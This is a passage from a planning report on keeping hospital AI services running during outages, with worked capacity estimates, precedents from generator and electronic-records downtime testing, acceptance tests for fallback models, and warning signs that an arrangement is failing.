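**Medication queries.** In the busiest hour, staff ask 120 questions about doses and drug interactions, and they can wait up to ten minutes for an answer. That is too short for people to notice an outage, find the backup and log in, so the group always shows the result from an ordinary drug database beside the model's answer. The database runs in each hospital, and nobody has to start it in an emergency.

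A local database can warn of a drug interaction only if it has an up-to-date list of the patient's drugs. In one case in the Joint Commission's alert, a patient with a blood clot began taking warfarin while the electronic records were down. Nobody received the usual warning that another of the patient's drugs strengthened warfarin's effect, laboratory results were also slow, and the patient developed a gastrointestinal bleed.

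If the database settles 80 percent of the questions, 24 an hour go to pharmacists on a telephone hotline. At five minutes each, that is two hours of work per hour, so two pharmacists would fall behind. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that calls arrive at random and vary in length, gives these waits:

| Pharmacists on the hotline | Average wait | Callers who wait more than ten minutes |
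|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 minutes | 6% |
| 4 | 26 seconds | 0.3% |

The group assigns four. Without the database, the same questions would need more than ten.

For normal use, the group runs the model on a host shared with other hospitals because a rare dosing error is much easier to find in the pooled records of fifty hospitals, even though a small local model might answer well enough. The group also has the software test the model each morning on 50 questions with known dangerous interactions, drawn at random from a larger set, and withdraw the model if it misses one. A model that misses 5 percent of such interactions has an 8 percent chance of passing on a given day (0.95 to the 50th power).

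**Network defence.** When the group lists its services, it finds that network defence is two separate services. The first, searching the group's own software for flaws before an attacker finds them, needs a very capable model but can wait four weeks. The group therefore keeps no fallback for it and uses a central provider that checks its customers' identities and monitors how they use the model.

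The second is sorting security alerts during an attack, when the group plans to cut its own internet connection. It can go without this for one hour at most. Suppose 90 alerts arrive each hour and an analyst needs eight minutes for each. Reading them all would take 12 analysts, and the group employs six. If a model sorts the alerts first, analysts only have to read the 15 an hour it passes on and check about four of the 75 it dismisses for mistakes. That is about two and a half hours of work per hour, which requires three analysts on each of two 12-hour shifts. All six would then work every day, so for a four-week attack the group needs a contract with an outside security firm.

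The group runs this model locally all the time, which keeps details of the group's weaknesses in the building and gives the analysts practice with the model. At 1,200 tokens an alert, the group needs 30 tokens a second. RigBase measured 68.8 tokens a second on a 128 GB machine, which falls to about 34 after the same allowance for reading. A second machine at another hospital takes over if the first breaks down.

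Most of the potential harm is to the group itself, because an intruder who took over the model could use it to attack the hospital's systems. *AI is on both sides of the firewall* (Lewis, 2026) stresses strict authorization for AI in hospitals. The model should read copies of the alerts and be unable to change anything. Sorting alerts doesn't require the ability to build exploits, so the group should look for a model without it. Someone outside the security team should read the model's logs.

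| | Clinical notes | Medication queries | Searching for flaws | Sorting alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact tolerance | 12 hours | 10 minutes | 4 weeks | 1 hour |
| Usual arrangement | Central hosting | Shared host | Central hosting | Local running |
| Fallback | Small local model | Database and pharmacists | None | Second local machine |
| Peak load on the fallback | 25 tokens a second | 24 calls an hour | – | 30 tokens a second |
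| Capacity of the fallback | 60 tokens a second on three machines | 48 calls an hour | – | 34 tokens a second |
| Staff during an outage | 5 extra shifts a day | 4 pharmacists at the peak | None | 6 analysts a day |

The answers differ because the services fail in different ways. Notes can be delayed, but doing them all by hand is exhausting. Medication queries need prompt answers, but ordinary software can provide most of them. Alerts need sorting when the group has cut itself off, whereas the search for flaws can stop until the connection returns.

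### What hospitals already test

American hospitals have tested emergency generators on a fixed schedule for many years. *Revisiting the Three-Year Four-Hour EPSS Load Test Requirements from NFPA 110-2010*, by the engineering firm SSR, quotes the federal inspection text, which requires a weekly inspection, a 30-minute run under load 12 times a year and a four-hour run every three years. The monthly test must begin with a real or simulated loss of power. Under Joint Commission's *Generator* (2016), a page from its home-care manual, the test is invalid if staff start the engine first. In a real failure, the equipment has to detect the loss and supply power within ten seconds from a cold start. A test of the local model has the same flaw if staff open the model before they disconnect the network, because it doesn't show whether the model will start during an outage.

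For electronic records, the closest precedent is ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a self-assessment guide from the US government's office for health information technology. It recommends:

- an unannounced downtime drill at least once a year
- for large hospitals, a distant backup site that can take over in less than eight hours, with a test every quarter
- a read-only copy of the records, updated at least hourly if possible and tested weekly
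- enough paper forms in each care area for at least eight hours
- a way to alert staff that doesn't depend on the failed system, such as a list of mobile numbers, because email and internet telephones may be down too
- a log of every downtime test, and a detailed review of any unexpected outage longer than 24 hours

An eight-hour supply of paper lasts until the backup site's deadline but falls far short of four weeks, so a hospital also needs a way to print or buy more.

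CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires hospitals to test their emergency plans twice a year. At least one test must be a full-scale or functional exercise, in which staff act out the response. The other can be a discussion. CMS (2021) also tells hospitals not to repeat the same scenario each year, and excuses them from the next full-scale exercise if a real emergency activates the plan. An AI team could likewise vary its scenarios and count real outages as exercises. Central models fail often enough to provide several of these a year, if someone records what happened.

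None of these schedules was designed for language models, though they suit the machines, logins and staff around a model fairly well. A generator test only needs to check whether the generator supplies power, but a model can start on time and still give bad answers, so the tests below include one for answer quality.

### Acceptance tests

The hospital group should run these tests before it relies on an arrangement and repeat them afterwards. The pass marks are suggestions for this invented group.

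| Test | What the team does | Pass mark | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect without warning | Cuts one hospital's internet link in a busy hour | No service exceeds its tolerance, and nobody prepared beforehand | Machines monthly, staff twice a year |
| Time the switch | Measures from the cut to the first usable answer | Medication 10 minutes, alerts 1 hour, notes 2 hours | At every disconnection |
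| Check degraded work | Two doctors compare 300 notes from the fallback with the patients' records | No error that could seriously harm a patient | Twice a year, and after any change of model |
| Reconnect | Restores the link and looks for 20 planted requests in the logs | All 20 present, no gaps, and every note in the right patient's record within 24 hours | At every staff drill |
| Revoke a licence | Asks the provider to refuse renewal for one test machine, then keeps the machine offline | The model stops by the expiry time, and the fallback takes over within tolerance | Yearly |
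| Install an urgent update | Sends out a harmless update as if it were a security fix | Every machine has it within 24 hours, and staff can restore the old version in 30 minutes | Twice a year |

Machines need testing more often than people do because a few successes are weak evidence of reliability. A fallback that starts only 80 percent of the time would pass four quarterly tests in a row 41 percent of the time, but 12 monthly tests only 7 percent of the time. Monthly tests can be short, but at least once a year one ward should work on the fallback for several days, because a short test won't reveal a machine that slows down as its disk fills or a rota that leaves nobody to check notes at the weekend.

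Each hospital should pass its own drill. Walders told Fierce Healthcare that large organisations often prepare well at group level but fall short at individual sites. The first drill should involve a single ward, and a senior clinician should be able to end any drill that puts a patient at risk.

The two-hour mark for notes is far stricter than the 12-hour tolerance, so it leaves time to try again or call for help. ONC likewise suggests deciding to activate the backup site before an outage reaches two hours. The group could also require that 99 percent of conversations already under way continue with their history intact, which is about what Pandey and Singh achieved.

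Even if a test of 300 notes finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence (the upper limit is about 3/n for n cases). At this group's volume, that is up to 12 seriously wrong notes a day, so a doctor still has to read each note before signing it. If the doctor misses an error, the hospital can report it to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation whose reporting network has accepted AI errors since August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Someone outside the hospital then learns of the error even when no provider hosts the model.

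The hospital group's local models are open-weight and have no licence to revoke. Its version of that test is an internal recall, in which IT staff order the notes model taken off every machine and then check that no copy still responds, including copies on doctors' laptops. One hour would be a fair limit. If the group later rents a closed model with a time-limited licence, it should run the test in the table, because the seller's description of what happens at expiry may be wrong.

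### Signs that an arrangement is failing

Some fallbacks deteriorate between tests. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the organisation has let the old way of working disappear, and wants firms to treat each fictional fallback they discover as a serious finding.

An outdated model is the easiest sign to misread, because age alone isn't a problem. A two-year-old model that still passes tests on this month's cases can stay in use. The group should worry if the model fails on recent cases, if nobody knows which version is installed, or if the central model's instructions have changed and the local copy still has the old ones.

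Missing logs are more serious. The number of notes in the patients' records should match the number in the machine's log, and a gap that recurs on one person's shifts needs an explanation. Heavy use of a reserve machine when there is no outage also needs one. The central service may have become too slow to use, which ONC counts as downtime, or somebody may prefer a model that the provider can't see.

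Staff can lose the ability to work without AI even if every machine passes its test. Walders suggests that clinicians ask themselves when they last wrote a prescription or a laboratory order without the computer. The hospital group can check for this loss of skill by timing handwritten notes in each drill. If lack of practice raised the time per note from 15 minutes to 25, the extra work in a full outage would double to 50 shifts a day.

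People may also lose the authority to overrule a system. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse whose story combines the experiences of real nurses. She spends a week looking for somebody who can override the AI that sets her shifts and finds no one. A hospital should know who on each shift is authorized to switch a model off, and that person should have done it at least once.

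The last sign is a fallback that uses the same login as the system it replaces. Many hospitals check every password through one central service, often in the cloud. If that service is unreachable, staff can't log in to the local model, even if it has power and weights and they are trained to use it. ONC notes that the emergency copy of the records may need its own login details, and that staff must be able to find them. The surest way to detect the problem is to block both the login service and the internet link during a drill and see who can still log in.
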